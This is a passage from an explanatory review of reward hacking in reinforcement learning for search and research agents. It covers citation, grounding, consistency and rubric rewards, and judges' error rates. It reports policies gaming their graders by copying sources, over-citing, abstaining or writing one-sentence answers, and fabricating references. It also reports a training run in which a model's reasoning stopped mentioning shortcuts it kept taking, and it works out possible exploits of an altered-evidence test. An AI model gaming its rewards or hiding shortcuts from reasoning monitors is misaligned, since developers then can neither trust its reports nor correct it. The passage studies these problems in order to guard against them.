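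A model can also game a citation check by copying, since a sentence taken word for word from the snippet it cites always has full support. Shao and colleagues mention copying to maximize citation precision as a hack that their changing rubrics can detect and penalize, but they don't report how often it occurred.

The evidence for splitting comes from mathematics, where Rahman and colleagues' policy divided its correct steps into smaller ones, which raised the share of correct steps. An average over claims has the same weakness, and the DR Tulu formula doesn't specify how much content each claim must contain.

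Dropping a claim that no source supports is often right, but it becomes a hack when the claim was true and the reader needed it. The extreme case is a response that makes no claims. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents that could reply "not enough information". When that reply earned a fixed reward of 0.05, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, an agent trained without example solutions refused 99.9 percent of questions and got none right. In any group of responses without a right answer, refusals had the highest reward, so even a small reward was enough for training to favor them. This experiment rewarded abstaining, not citations, but a citation reward that gave full marks to an empty answer would create the same incentive.

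The researchers avoided the collapse by lowering the reward for abstaining on questions the model could usually answer, and adjusting it when refusals became too common. With their best setting, an agent first trained to imitate example solutions was right on 66.2 percent of the questions it chose to answer, up from 55.9 percent. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only slightly, from 55.2 to 52.9 percent.

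### The redundancy penalty

Zhang and colleagues also designed their citation reward knowing that a policy might cite everything. Their judge receives the question, the right answer, a list of the facts needed to reach it, and the passages that the policy cited. It counts how many of the facts the passages contain, which gives the coverage score, $R_{\text{cov}}$. The judge doesn't compare the passages with what the policy wrote.

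A policy could maximize coverage by citing every passage it retrieved. To discourage this, the judge also rates how many of the citations are redundant or irrelevant, which sets a penalty, $R_{\text{red}}$, of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The penalty is 1 when more than about half of the citations are redundant or irrelevant, so a policy past that point can add more of them without increasing the penalty.

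The advantage of a response combines three scores:

$$A=2\,z(R_{\text{outcome}})+3\,z(R_{\text{cov}})-z(R_{\text{red}}),$$

where $z$ is the distance from the group mean in standard deviations.

Each score is divided by its own standard deviation, so the raw sizes of the coverage gain and the penalty don't affect the advantage. Suppose half of a group cites everything and gets a coverage of 1.0 and a penalty of 1, while the other half cites selectively and gets 0.9 and 0. Each $z$ is then either +1 or −1, so citing everything contributes $3-1=+2$ to the advantage and citing selectively contributes $-3+1=-2$. These contributions would be the same if the coverage gain were 0.01 instead of 0.1.

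In a real group, coverage also varies for other reasons, so it correlates less with citing everything. If citing everything doesn't affect the outcome, it still earns a net reward whenever its correlation with coverage is more than a third of its correlation with the penalty. If every response in the group is equally redundant, the penalty has no effect.

These calculations show what the formula allows, not what happened in training. In one response in the paper, the trained policy made three searches, retrieved fifteen passages and cited only three of them. But Zhang and colleagues report no comparison that removes the penalty, so we can't tell whether the policy would have cited everything without it. *Chaining the Evidence* caps the number of citations instead.

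### How accurate citation judges are

Rewards for relevance or support depend on the judge, which can be too strict as well as too lenient. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on excerpts from computer science papers. GPT-4o accepted 16 to 17 percent of the correct citations when it saw only the cited paper's abstract, and 36 to 38 percent when it saw the full text. It accepted no incorrect citations. The paper attributes the rejections of correct citations to missing knowledge of the field and small differences in terminology. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures may not hold for current judges.

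A judge that rejects a citation when the claim and the source use different terms would encourage copying, because a policy can improve its score by repeating the source's wording.

People also accept citations that don't directly support a claim. When Choi and colleagues audited 100 passages for *ATTRICITE*, they found that the cited paper directly supported the claim in 68, partly supported it in five, gave background in 20, and was merely related in six. A judge that required direct support would mark down nearly a third of these citations, although published authors had chosen them. Experts don't fully agree on what counts as a good citation either. Choi and colleagues' annotators agreed 72.7 percent of the time on whether alternative citations were appropriate.

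Even checking whether a source exists can be hard. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked up references in five databases of papers and court cases, and the results matched human labels for only 46 percent of a sample of 50. Adding a judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96 percent. But 88 percent of the sampled references were real, so a judge that accepted every reference would have scored 88 percent.

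A second sample of 150 references included more invented ones. After weighting this sample to match the full set of references, the combined system was right 71.9 percent of the time, while accepting every reference would have been right 54.6 percent of the time. The system caught 78 percent of the invented references, but 12 of the 60 sampled references it called invented were real. Naboulsi labelled both samples alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

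The judge also changed during the study. It labeled 36.9 percent of the first 16,500 references as invented and 49.1 percent of the next 7,500, although the mix of references was nearly the same. During the second period, it more often gave a verdict without looking anything up. That problem later went away, but the share labeled as invented was still 49.8 percent. In a training run, a shift like this would lower the reward even if the policy hadn't changed, and a developer watching only the reward could wrongly conclude that the citations had gotten worse.

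A weaker judge does not always cause serious problems. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT-4.1-mini and the larger model that wrote their rubrics with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3 with Qwen3-8B and 59.6 with the original models. On ScholarQA, where citations count toward the score, the results were 85.3 and 85.8. These runs used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps, which may have been too few for a policy to find the weaker judge's flaws.

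### Fake citations and training rewards

Naboulsi built this checking system to find out whether training rewards cause models to invent references. The idea is plausible because a grader who never checks references can't tell invented ones from real ones. If such graders prefer answers with references, training should make models invent more of them.

The study compared finished models and trained none. The models had no search tool. The outcome was whether the whole response contained at least one invented reference. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third had a well-known source, a third had a real but obscure source, and a third asked about things that don't exist.

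The first 12 models came from three open families (Tülu 3 at two sizes, and OLMo 2). Each family included the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and the final stage of training. Naboulsi later added three more models.

The first hypothesis was that post-training would increase the rate of invented references most for obscure sources, which are real but which the model is unlikely to remember. On questions about these sources, the estimated share of responses with an invented reference rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after the final stage. But the rise was not reliably steeper than for well-known sources. The ratio of the two slopes, measured in odds, was 1.09 with 12 models (95 percent interval 0.98 to 1.21) and 0.93 with 15 (0.86 to 1.01).

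This result counts against the specific prediction more than against the general idea. A grader who never checks references would reward invented ones on every kind of question, including those with a well-known source, and that could cause the broad rise Naboulsi found.

The second hypothesis was that asking for citations would increase invention more in post-trained models than in base models. The results strongly support it.

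| Models | Neutral question (%) | At least two citations requested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2 | 73.7 |
| 4 base models, after the addition | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| 11 post-trained models, after the addition | 35.2 | 74.9 |

Length doesn't explain the increase. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the rate in the nine post-trained models was about 45 percent, about 28 points lower than when it asked for citations. The low rates in base models don't mean that they are more careful. The three original base models gave any reference at all in only 5 to 21 percent of responses, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, invented references in 72 percent of its responses when asked for citations.

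A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. If a model can't look anything up but tries to comply with a request for two citations, it will invent some, even if no reward ever favoured fake ones. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study can't distinguish this explanation from reward hacking.

Rewards are less likely to be the main cause because most of the rise in invented references came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Compared with base models, the odds of an invented reference were 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times higher after preference optimization, with no further increase in the final stage. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if other models, themselves trained with rewards, wrote some of the example answers.

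Another experiment tested whether a careless grader would favour models that invent more citations. A simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations rated the final OLMo 2 model above its base version in 85.8 percent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6 percent, close to chance, so the scorer was responding to the number of citations rather than how convincing they looked. This shows that a reward for citing more would favour these models, but not that their developers used such a reward.

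Naboulsi says that fake citations may be reward hacking but that the study doesn't prove it. A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for every citation and the second only for citations that exist, and compare how often each invents citations. The branched DR Tulu run has a similar design, but its reward already included a check of every identifier against the search results, so it can't show how a model behaves when its citations are rewarded without being checked.

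## Faithfulness checks

Researchers call reasoning "faithful" in two senses. Grounding means that the text agrees with the retrieved evidence, and causal faithfulness means that the written reasoning produced the answer. Rewarding one doesn't necessarily produce the other. A citation judge can establish that a source supports a claim, but the policy may have chosen the claim before it found the source. It may likewise have chosen an answer before it wrote the reasoning.

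Suppose two search agents have to find out when a bridge opened. Both retrieve a page that gives the year as 1932 and write "The page gives 1932, so the answer is 1932". Agent A took the year from the page, while Agent B remembered it from its training data and wrote the sentence to fit. The transcripts are identical, so a judge that reads only the transcripts has no basis for scoring them differently, even if it is a larger model.

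A researcher can tell the two agents apart by changing the year on the page to 1935 and letting both continue from there. A then answers 1935 and B still answers 1932, so the page influenced A's answer. A's written reasoning may still have played no part, since A could have copied the year straight from the page. To test the reasoning, the researcher would have to change the year there but not on the page, and check whether A's answer changes to match. Zhou and colleagues cite several earlier studies that altered a model's reasoning in this way.

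Such tests can also mislead, because an agent that uses its evidence well may compare the altered page with other sources, reject it, and keep the same answer.

An agent can also answer well while writing poorly grounded text, as the format-trained Search-R1 checkpoint did. Zhou and colleagues examined another finished agent, DeSA-7B, which answered 42.4 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 16 percent of its thinking passages to be grounded in the search results.

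### VERITAS

Zhou and colleagues added the two small sub-rewards to the outcome reward as part of a training method called VERITAS. VERITAS has three measures, one for each point where a search agent moves from one kind of output to the next.

| Measure | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Think-search | Does the query follow from the thought before it? | A judge, or a model trained to detect whether one text implies another |
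| Information-think | Does the thought after a search draw on the results? | The 14-billion-parameter judge |
| Think-answer | Does the last thought support the answer? | A string match |

The researchers left think-search out of the reward because existing agents already did well on it. All three measures compare one piece of text with another. Information-think measures whether the reasoning is grounded in the retrieved information. A policy can pass think-answer by writing the answer in its last thought, regardless of what produced that answer, so think-answer doesn't establish causal faithfulness, even though it sounds closer to it than information-think does.

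They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way as Search-R1, with the new rewards added, and tested it on seven question sets.

| Reward | Right answers (%) | Information-think | Think-answer | Think-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 0.608 | 0.808 | 0.846 |
| With information-think | 44.7 | 0.697 | 0.869 | 0.842 |
| With think-answer | 43.9 | 0.652 | 0.865 | 0.860 |
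| With both | 44.5 | 0.693 | 0.870 | 0.856 |

With both rewards, the information-think score rose by 8.5 points (a relative gain of 14 percent) and the think-answer score by 6.2 points (7.7 percent).

Zhou and colleagues used the same checks for the training reward and the final scores: their 14-billion-parameter judge, and a string match for the think-answer score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no part in the reward, but they used it only on agents that other groups had trained. The gains therefore show that training raised the reward, which would also have happened if the policy had learned to exploit the judge. The judge may also have become less accurate as the policy changed, since it agreed with Claude much less often on the Search-R1 checkpoint trained with a format reward.

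The runs with a single added reward offer a partial check for reward hacking. The policy trained with the information-think reward was not rewarded for stating its answer in its last thought, but its think-answer score still rose from 0.808 to 0.869. The policy trained with the think-answer reward also improved on information-think, though by less. A policy that had only found a flaw in one reward would have no obvious reason to improve on the other. However, the information-think reward lowered the think-answer score on two sets of general questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

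The accuracy gain was small but probably real. Three further runs with the information-think reward scored 44.2, 44.6 and 44.5 percent, all above Search-R1's 43.1, although the Search-R1 score comes from a single checkpoint. With both rewards, two of the seven question sets accounted for about 70 percent of the average gain. One of them, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions, so its rise from 43.2 to 46.4 percent is four more correct answers.

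The timing of the new rewards also mattered. In the runs above, the policy was rewarded only for right answers for one pass through the data, and the new rewards then grew to full strength over half a pass. When the information-think reward was active from the start, its score reached 0.766 instead of 0.697, but accuracy was 43.3 percent instead of 44.7. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that the early reward kept the policy from exploring different ways to reason.

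The evidence for hacking is weak. Accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's, and no independent judge checked whether the extra grounding was genuine. On 2Wiki, whose questions require several facts, the early reward raised the information-think score from 0.354 to 0.595, and accuracy was slightly higher (42.9 against 42.3 percent). The policy may have exploited the judge, or it may have learned to discuss its sources more carefully without getting better at finding answers.

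### Tool-call hacking

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reward agents directly for depending on evidence in *Proof-of-Use*. They define tool-call hacking as earning high rewards through valid tool calls and right answers when the policy's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They consider search tools especially vulnerable. When an agent runs code, an error usually shows in the result. Search results affect the answer only through how the agent reads them, so an agent can ignore them and still appear to have used them.

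The researchers describe two signs of the problem. One is that the policy comes to rely on a narrow set of tools. When they trained a version of an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools but only format and answer rewards, it sent 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and 3.2 percent to the browser that opens the pages it finds. This is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent can send every query to one search engine and still read the results carefully.

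The other sign, which is much more direct evidence, is that changing the search results doesn't change the reasoning or the answer. Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's entire response with the word "content", and DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. They report that this happened consistently across questions, but give no rate.

### The Proof-of-Use rewards

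Proof-of-Use gives every search result an identifier. From its second step on, the policy must begin each thought by stating, yes or no, whether the latest results were helpful. If yes, it then lists the identifiers of the results it relies on; otherwise it cites nothing.

A program gives a step +1 if the tags are valid, the verdict matches the presence or absence of citations, and every identifier exists, and −1 otherwise. The citation reward is the average of these scores over all steps after the first. A policy can earn the full citation reward by declaring every result unhelpful and citing nothing.

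A second reward tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy assigns to "yes" after reading the real results, and $q'$ the probability after the system has altered them. The reward is

$$R_{\text{evidence}}=\begin{cases}q-q' & \text{if the verdict was yes},\\ q'-q & \text{if the verdict was no}.\end{cases}$$

If the policy answers yes, meaning the results are helpful, the system replaces the cited results with text on an unrelated subject. A policy that relied on them should then become less confident. If the policy answers no, the system replaces one result with a passage that another model wrote to look relevant, and the policy should become more confident that the results are helpful. The test takes little compute because the policy doesn't write a new response, and the system only recalculates the probability of the verdict, at one randomly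 chosen step per response in the main runs.

The table shows invented probabilities for four policies. The first, second and fourth said yes to the real results, and the third said no.

| Policy | $q$ | $q'$ | Citation reward | Evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the results and uses them | 0.95 | 0.10 | +1 | +0.85 |
| Always says yes and cites a valid identifier | 0.99 | 0.99 | +1 | 0 |
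| Always says no | 0.01 | 0.01 | +1 | 0 |
| Checks the subject, then answers from memory | 0.95 | 0.05 | +1 | +0.90 |

The policies that always say yes or always say no show why decorative text fails this test. A judge reading a single transcript might find either policy convincing, but the evidence reward depends on the difference between two situations. A fixed phrase receives no reward because it is the same in both.

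The last part of the reward concerns the answer. One judge score, $R_{\text{support}}$, measures how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and another, $R_{\text{correct}}$, compares the answer with the reference. Their mix changes during training:

$$R_{\text{answer}}=\alpha R_{\text{support}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{correct}},\qquad \alpha=\sigma\big(\kappa(\tau-\bar c)\big).$$

Here $\bar c$ is a running average of the correctness scores, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ sets how quickly the mix changes, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Support has more weight while the policy is often wrong, and the weight shifts to correctness as its answers improve.

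The total reward is the average of the citation, evidence and answer rewards, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. A correct answer from memory, without any tool call, therefore earns at most 0.33. A response with valid citations and a perfectly sensitive verdict earns 0.67 even if its answer is wrong and unsupported.

This schedule reverses the one in VERITAS, which rewarded right answers first and grounding later. Both groups report that their order worked better than the alternative they tried. Their results may differ because Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their policy on examples from GPT-5 that followed the citation rules, while the VERITAS policy started as a base model and had to learn to search during training.

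### Results and ablations

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on seven question sets. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the sets. As before, F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Agent | Judge's score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the GPT-5 examples only | 41.9 | 35.5 |
| DeepResearcher | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher with more tools | 60.2 | 52.6 |
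| Proof-of-Use | 67.4 | 57.2 |

Proof-of-Use had the highest average on both measures. Its lead over DeepResearcher with more tools was 7.2 points on the judge's score but 4.6 on F1. The judge's score may overstate its performance, because its training reward included a judge's rating of correctness.

Adding a deliberately irrelevant tool also lowered its score less than DeepResearcher's. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

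These comparisons can't show how much the evidence rewards contributed. The fine-tuned model did poorly before reinforcement learning, so the GPT-5 examples alone don't explain the result. But they may have given the policy a better starting point than DeepResearcher's. A fairer baseline would start from the same fine-tuned model and reward only format and correct answers.

The ablations are somewhat more informative. Testing two steps per response instead of one made training more stable and improved final performance, which suggests that the evidence reward helps. The policy learned more slowly and reached lower final performance with a fixed mix of support and correctness. Without the support reward, training was unstable and often collapsed. Ma and colleagues report these results as training curves and descriptions, without final scores.

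Better answers don't show that the policy depends on its evidence. The most direct support for that dependence comes from the test with the word "content", where the Proof-of-Use policy marked the results as unhelpful and turned to another tool. This improves on DeepResearcher's behaviour, but it closely resembles what the policy practised in training. A harder test would keep the subject and change a single fact, such as the year on the bridge page, then measure how often the reasoning and the answer change.

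### How a policy could game an altered-evidence test

The fourth policy in the table of invented examples earns the highest evidence reward, although it never uses the evidence. The reward tests only the verdict, and the altered text is about a different subject, so the policy can pass by recognizing the subject. Nothing else it writes affects this reward. The judge that scores support reads the answer and the cited evidence, so it can detect an unsupported answer but not one that the policy recalled from memory and the evidence happens to support.

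The passage inserted after a "no" only has to look relevant and may be false. A policy that detects the falsehood and still answers "no" gets no reward, while one that accepts any plausible passage gets the full reward. Training could therefore make the policy more likely to accept false passages.

The formula also favours citing too much. Suppose five search results all give the year the bridge opened. If the policy cites one of them, the system replaces only that one, and the other four still give the year. The verdict should stay at yes, so the policy gets almost no reward. If the policy cites all five, the system replaces all of them, the verdict changes to no, and the reward is close to 1.

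None of these three exploits appears in the paper's results. They follow from the formula, and a policy might never find them. A stronger test could change one fact and compare complete answers, but the policy would have to write a second response. The system would also need to know which answer should follow from the altered fact, which can be hard to work out when a question combines several sources.

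### Consistency rewards and the size of the judge

Some checks test only whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, without using retrieved evidence. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this with multiple-choice questions from law and medicine. When they trained a model on right answers to legal questions, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7 to 31 percent. Most of the increase came from responses that accepted several options in the reasoning but left some out of the answer, or that settled on one option in the reasoning but gave another as the answer.

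The researchers found that after this training, even right answers to the legal questions sometimes contradicted the reasoning before them (285 of 1,236). In those cases, the written reasoning can't be a full account of how the policy reached its answer.

CLARITY penalizes reasoning that contradicts the final answer. A 7-billion-parameter judge reads the reasoning without the answer and lists the options the reasoning endorses. The policy receives a penalty if this list differs from its answer or if the judge can't find a clear verdict on the options. The judge doesn't need to know law or medicine, because it only has to recognize statements such as "B is invalid".

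Before adding this reward, the researchers train the policy for 15 steps to discuss the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is correct. They then drop this requirement and reward correct answers and consistency instead. The full method also turns questions the model finds too easy into harder ones by recombining their options. The table gives averages over law and medicine for 7-billion-parameter policies.

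| Training | Right (%) | Consistent (%) | Right and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 90.5 | 35.5 |
| Right answers only | 61.1 | 75.3 | 51.4 |
| With the two-stage consistency method | 59.3 | 91.6 | 56.0 |
| With harder questions as well | 61.3 | 91.8 | 58.9 |

A different model, DeepSeek-V3, judged consistency in this evaluation, so the result is better evidence than VERITAS's scores, which came from its own training judge. Experts in each field also rated 50 responses on five-point scales. Average correctness rose from 3.3 with ordinary training to 3.5 with CLARITY, and readability rose from 3.1 to 3.2.

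The full method raised the share of answers that were both right and consistent by 7.5 points, but the share of right answers by only 0.2 points. Without the harder questions, the share of right answers fell slightly. The reward seems mainly to have improved the match between reasoning and answer. A policy earns the same consistency reward whether it gives the answer its reasoning favours or writes reasoning that favours the answer it would have given anyway.

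Lin and colleagues tested whether smaller models could detect the contradictions that DeepSeek-V3 had found. A 0.5-billion-parameter model detected 21 percent of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model 40 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter model 94 percent. When they trained a policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reasoning became simpler and more superficial. They describe this as a possible case of reward hacking, in which the policy writes text that a weak judge can easily follow.

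The larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, was not enough to prevent this. When the researchers used it but skipped the first stage of training, responses became much shorter and more often discussed the options in general terms. A thorough analysis of four options gives the policy several chances to contradict itself, but a response that says only "B fits the facts best" and answers B gives it none, even if the question needed far more thought. The judge's verdict on such a response would be accurate, so the flaw is in what the check rewards.

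### Training that changes only the text

The main objection to all these rewards is that they may change what a policy writes without changing what it does. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes written reasoning as a boon for AI safety researchers, who can read it to check on a model. If training makes the text look better without improving the behaviour, the reasoning becomes less useful for that purpose.

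*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

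If those features reliably indicate the number of hacks, the hacks the model openly mentioned fell by only about 10 percent, while the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although one small run of each kind leaves some doubt.

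The same concern applies to CLARITY. A contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer is a useful sign that the reasoning may not have produced the answer. Training against contradictions removes that sign, even if the reasoning still doesn't produce the answer.

Researchers who still reward reasoning text have some replies. Lin and colleagues found that contradictions became much more common when only right answers were rewarded, so leaving the text out of the reward doesn't keep it reliable. Zhou and colleagues argue that their policies' higher accuracy suggests grounding rewards improve more than wording. That is a fair argument, but the gain is only 1.4 to 1.6 points, so much of the change could be in the text alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn to game a monitor that reads their reasoning. They respond by rewarding the outcome along with the process and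 testing how the policy responds to altered evidence.

The rewards also differ in what they encourage a policy to hide. Google's reward accidentally penalized mentioning a shortcut, so a policy could score higher by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. VERITAS rewards discussing the search results and doesn't penalize admissions, so the policy has less reason to conceal anything. But a policy that answers from memory could still earn the grounding reward by adding an accurate summary of results it never used.

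## Rubric criteria marked by a judge

A single sentence can earn full marks on a rubric meant for a whole abstract. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write synthetic abstracts of biology papers that could stand in for a private collection. Each request listed eight attributes, including research area, organism, data type and study goal. A judge inferred the same attributes from the finished text, and the reward was the share that matched the request.

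The policy learned to write one-sentence summaries, although real abstracts in the collection average about 300 tokens. One summary mentioned only an experiment on synaptic plasticity and spatial memory in fruit flies, and it scored 8 out of 8. A word or phrase was enough to satisfy most attributes. The summary met "No disease mentioned" by leaving disease out. Another attribute required a study that relies on repeated tests of cells or animals, and the judge inferred this from the fruit flies.

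The judge checked each attribute separately, and no attribute required the text to read like an abstract. A separate measure of the texts' resemblance to real abstracts fell sharply during training. When Hu and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the best of nine earlier attempts at each request, resemblance stayed high and the policy matched about as many attributes as before.

### How criteria become targets

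This reward applies to the whole text, like most rubric rewards that researchers have studied. The reward is usually a weighted average of the judge's marks, as in DR Tulu. Meeting a criterion therefore adds the same amount whether or not the response meets the others, so the policy gains fastest from criteria that are easy to meet relative to their weight. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the judge uses this invented rubric.

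| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says clearly when the baby needs emergency care | 4 | met | not met |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | not met | met |
| Suggests a doctor's visit if the fever lasts | 2 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Response B earns more, although it leaves out what the parent most needs to know.

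*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a test of this incentive in which researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a checklist item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

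Developers use rubrics because the alternative, a judge's single overall rating, also has problems. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2026) reports that its best rubric reward improved on such ratings by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also grades answers with a rubric, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the policy became more capable.

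### A weak and a strong verifier

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the most detailed study of how policies exploit rubrics. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in their judges, Mahmoud and colleagues used ordinary judges and looked for the flaws that policies found on their own.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a collection of automatically written rubrics. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same criteria on 300 evaluation prompts, and the panel's marks were not used in the reward.

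To measure hacking, the researchers looked at criteria that the training verifier had begun to credit during a given stretch of training. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}.$$

The invented numbers below show how it works.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Newly credited criteria | 100 | 40 |
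| Rejected by all three panel judges | 39 | 26 |
| Accepted by at least one panel judge | 61 | 14 |
| Exploitation rate | 39% | 65% |

Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious. But the rate can rise even when the number of false credits falls, as it does here from 39 to 26, because the number of real improvements may fall faster. At a rate of 65 percent, most of the new credit is false, but not necessarily most of the total.

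The next table shows the verifiers' errors on the original model's responses, measured against the panel's majority verdict.

| Domain | Training verifier | Wrongly accepted (% of all verdicts) | Wrongly rejected (% of all verdicts) | Exploitation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | stayed at 15–21 |
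| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 4.4 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5 | 2.4 | stayed at 19–28 |

The error figures are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier marks as met. According to the panel, the original model missed about three-quarters of the medical criteria, which would put GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate there at roughly 14 percent. That is still far below 39 percent. Newly credited criteria are a small and unusual group, and the verifier is wrong about them much more often than it is overall.

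The policy trained with the weak verifier improved at first, but further training stopped helping. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy still met more criteria than the original model.

Results were similar on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. With the weak verifier, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

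Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. They repeated the weak-verifier medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't confined to small policies.

The panel members are also models and may share blind spots with the verifiers. The researchers compared the panel members' and verifiers' judgments with experts' labels for about 3,200 criteria in each domain, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5. Because the strong verifier agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did,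 some of the 15 to 28 percent of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The evidence against the weak verifier is firmer because it also agreed less with the experts.

### Three kinds of verifier error

To find out why the verifiers gave false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake in one sentence without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions, and three kinds of error recurred.

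The verifier may mark a compound criterion as met when the response satisfies only part of it. For example, a criterion might require a response to name three side effects of a drug and explain each one, and the verifier might accept a response that only names them. This error occurred even though the grading prompt instructed verifiers to require every part of a criterion. The prompt made an exception for lists introduced by words such as "including", where one example was enough.

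The judge may also treat implied content as stated. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

Fan and Yoon tested how much such credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied the criterion, leaving general statements in place. Of the responses each judge had credited before the deletion, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 percent and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the judges still credited 93.1 and 95.0 percent, respectively.

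The required content therefore affected the verdict less often than it should have. However, these responses came from policies in training, and some may have earned credit without containing the content, which would leave nothing to delete. The retention rates may be lower for ordinary responses. Fan and Yoon also found that, with either judge, the training reward rose while a stronger panel's score fell, but they trained only one policy per setting.

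The third kind of error is loose topical matching, where the verifier checks that the response is about the right subject but not that it meets the exact requirement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses but cites the rule. The judge wrongly marks the criterion that the agent should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions as met, because the agent kept the key secret.

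This example concerns an agent's behaviour while it works, which most rubric studies don't grade. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 human-labelled criteria, 1,615 for research reports and 843 for complete records of coding agents at work. They measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and its accuracy on criteria the output didn't meet. The best judge of reports scored 94.7 percent, and the best judge of coding records scored 89.4 percent. Coding records averaged 49,400 tokens, seven times as long as the reports, and the relevant evidence could be scattered across many tool calls.

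When judges marked four or five criteria per call on coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the effect was small and mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues had the judge mark all of a response's criteria in one call. Marking them separately in a check on medical responses changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points, so batching probably doesn't explain their results.

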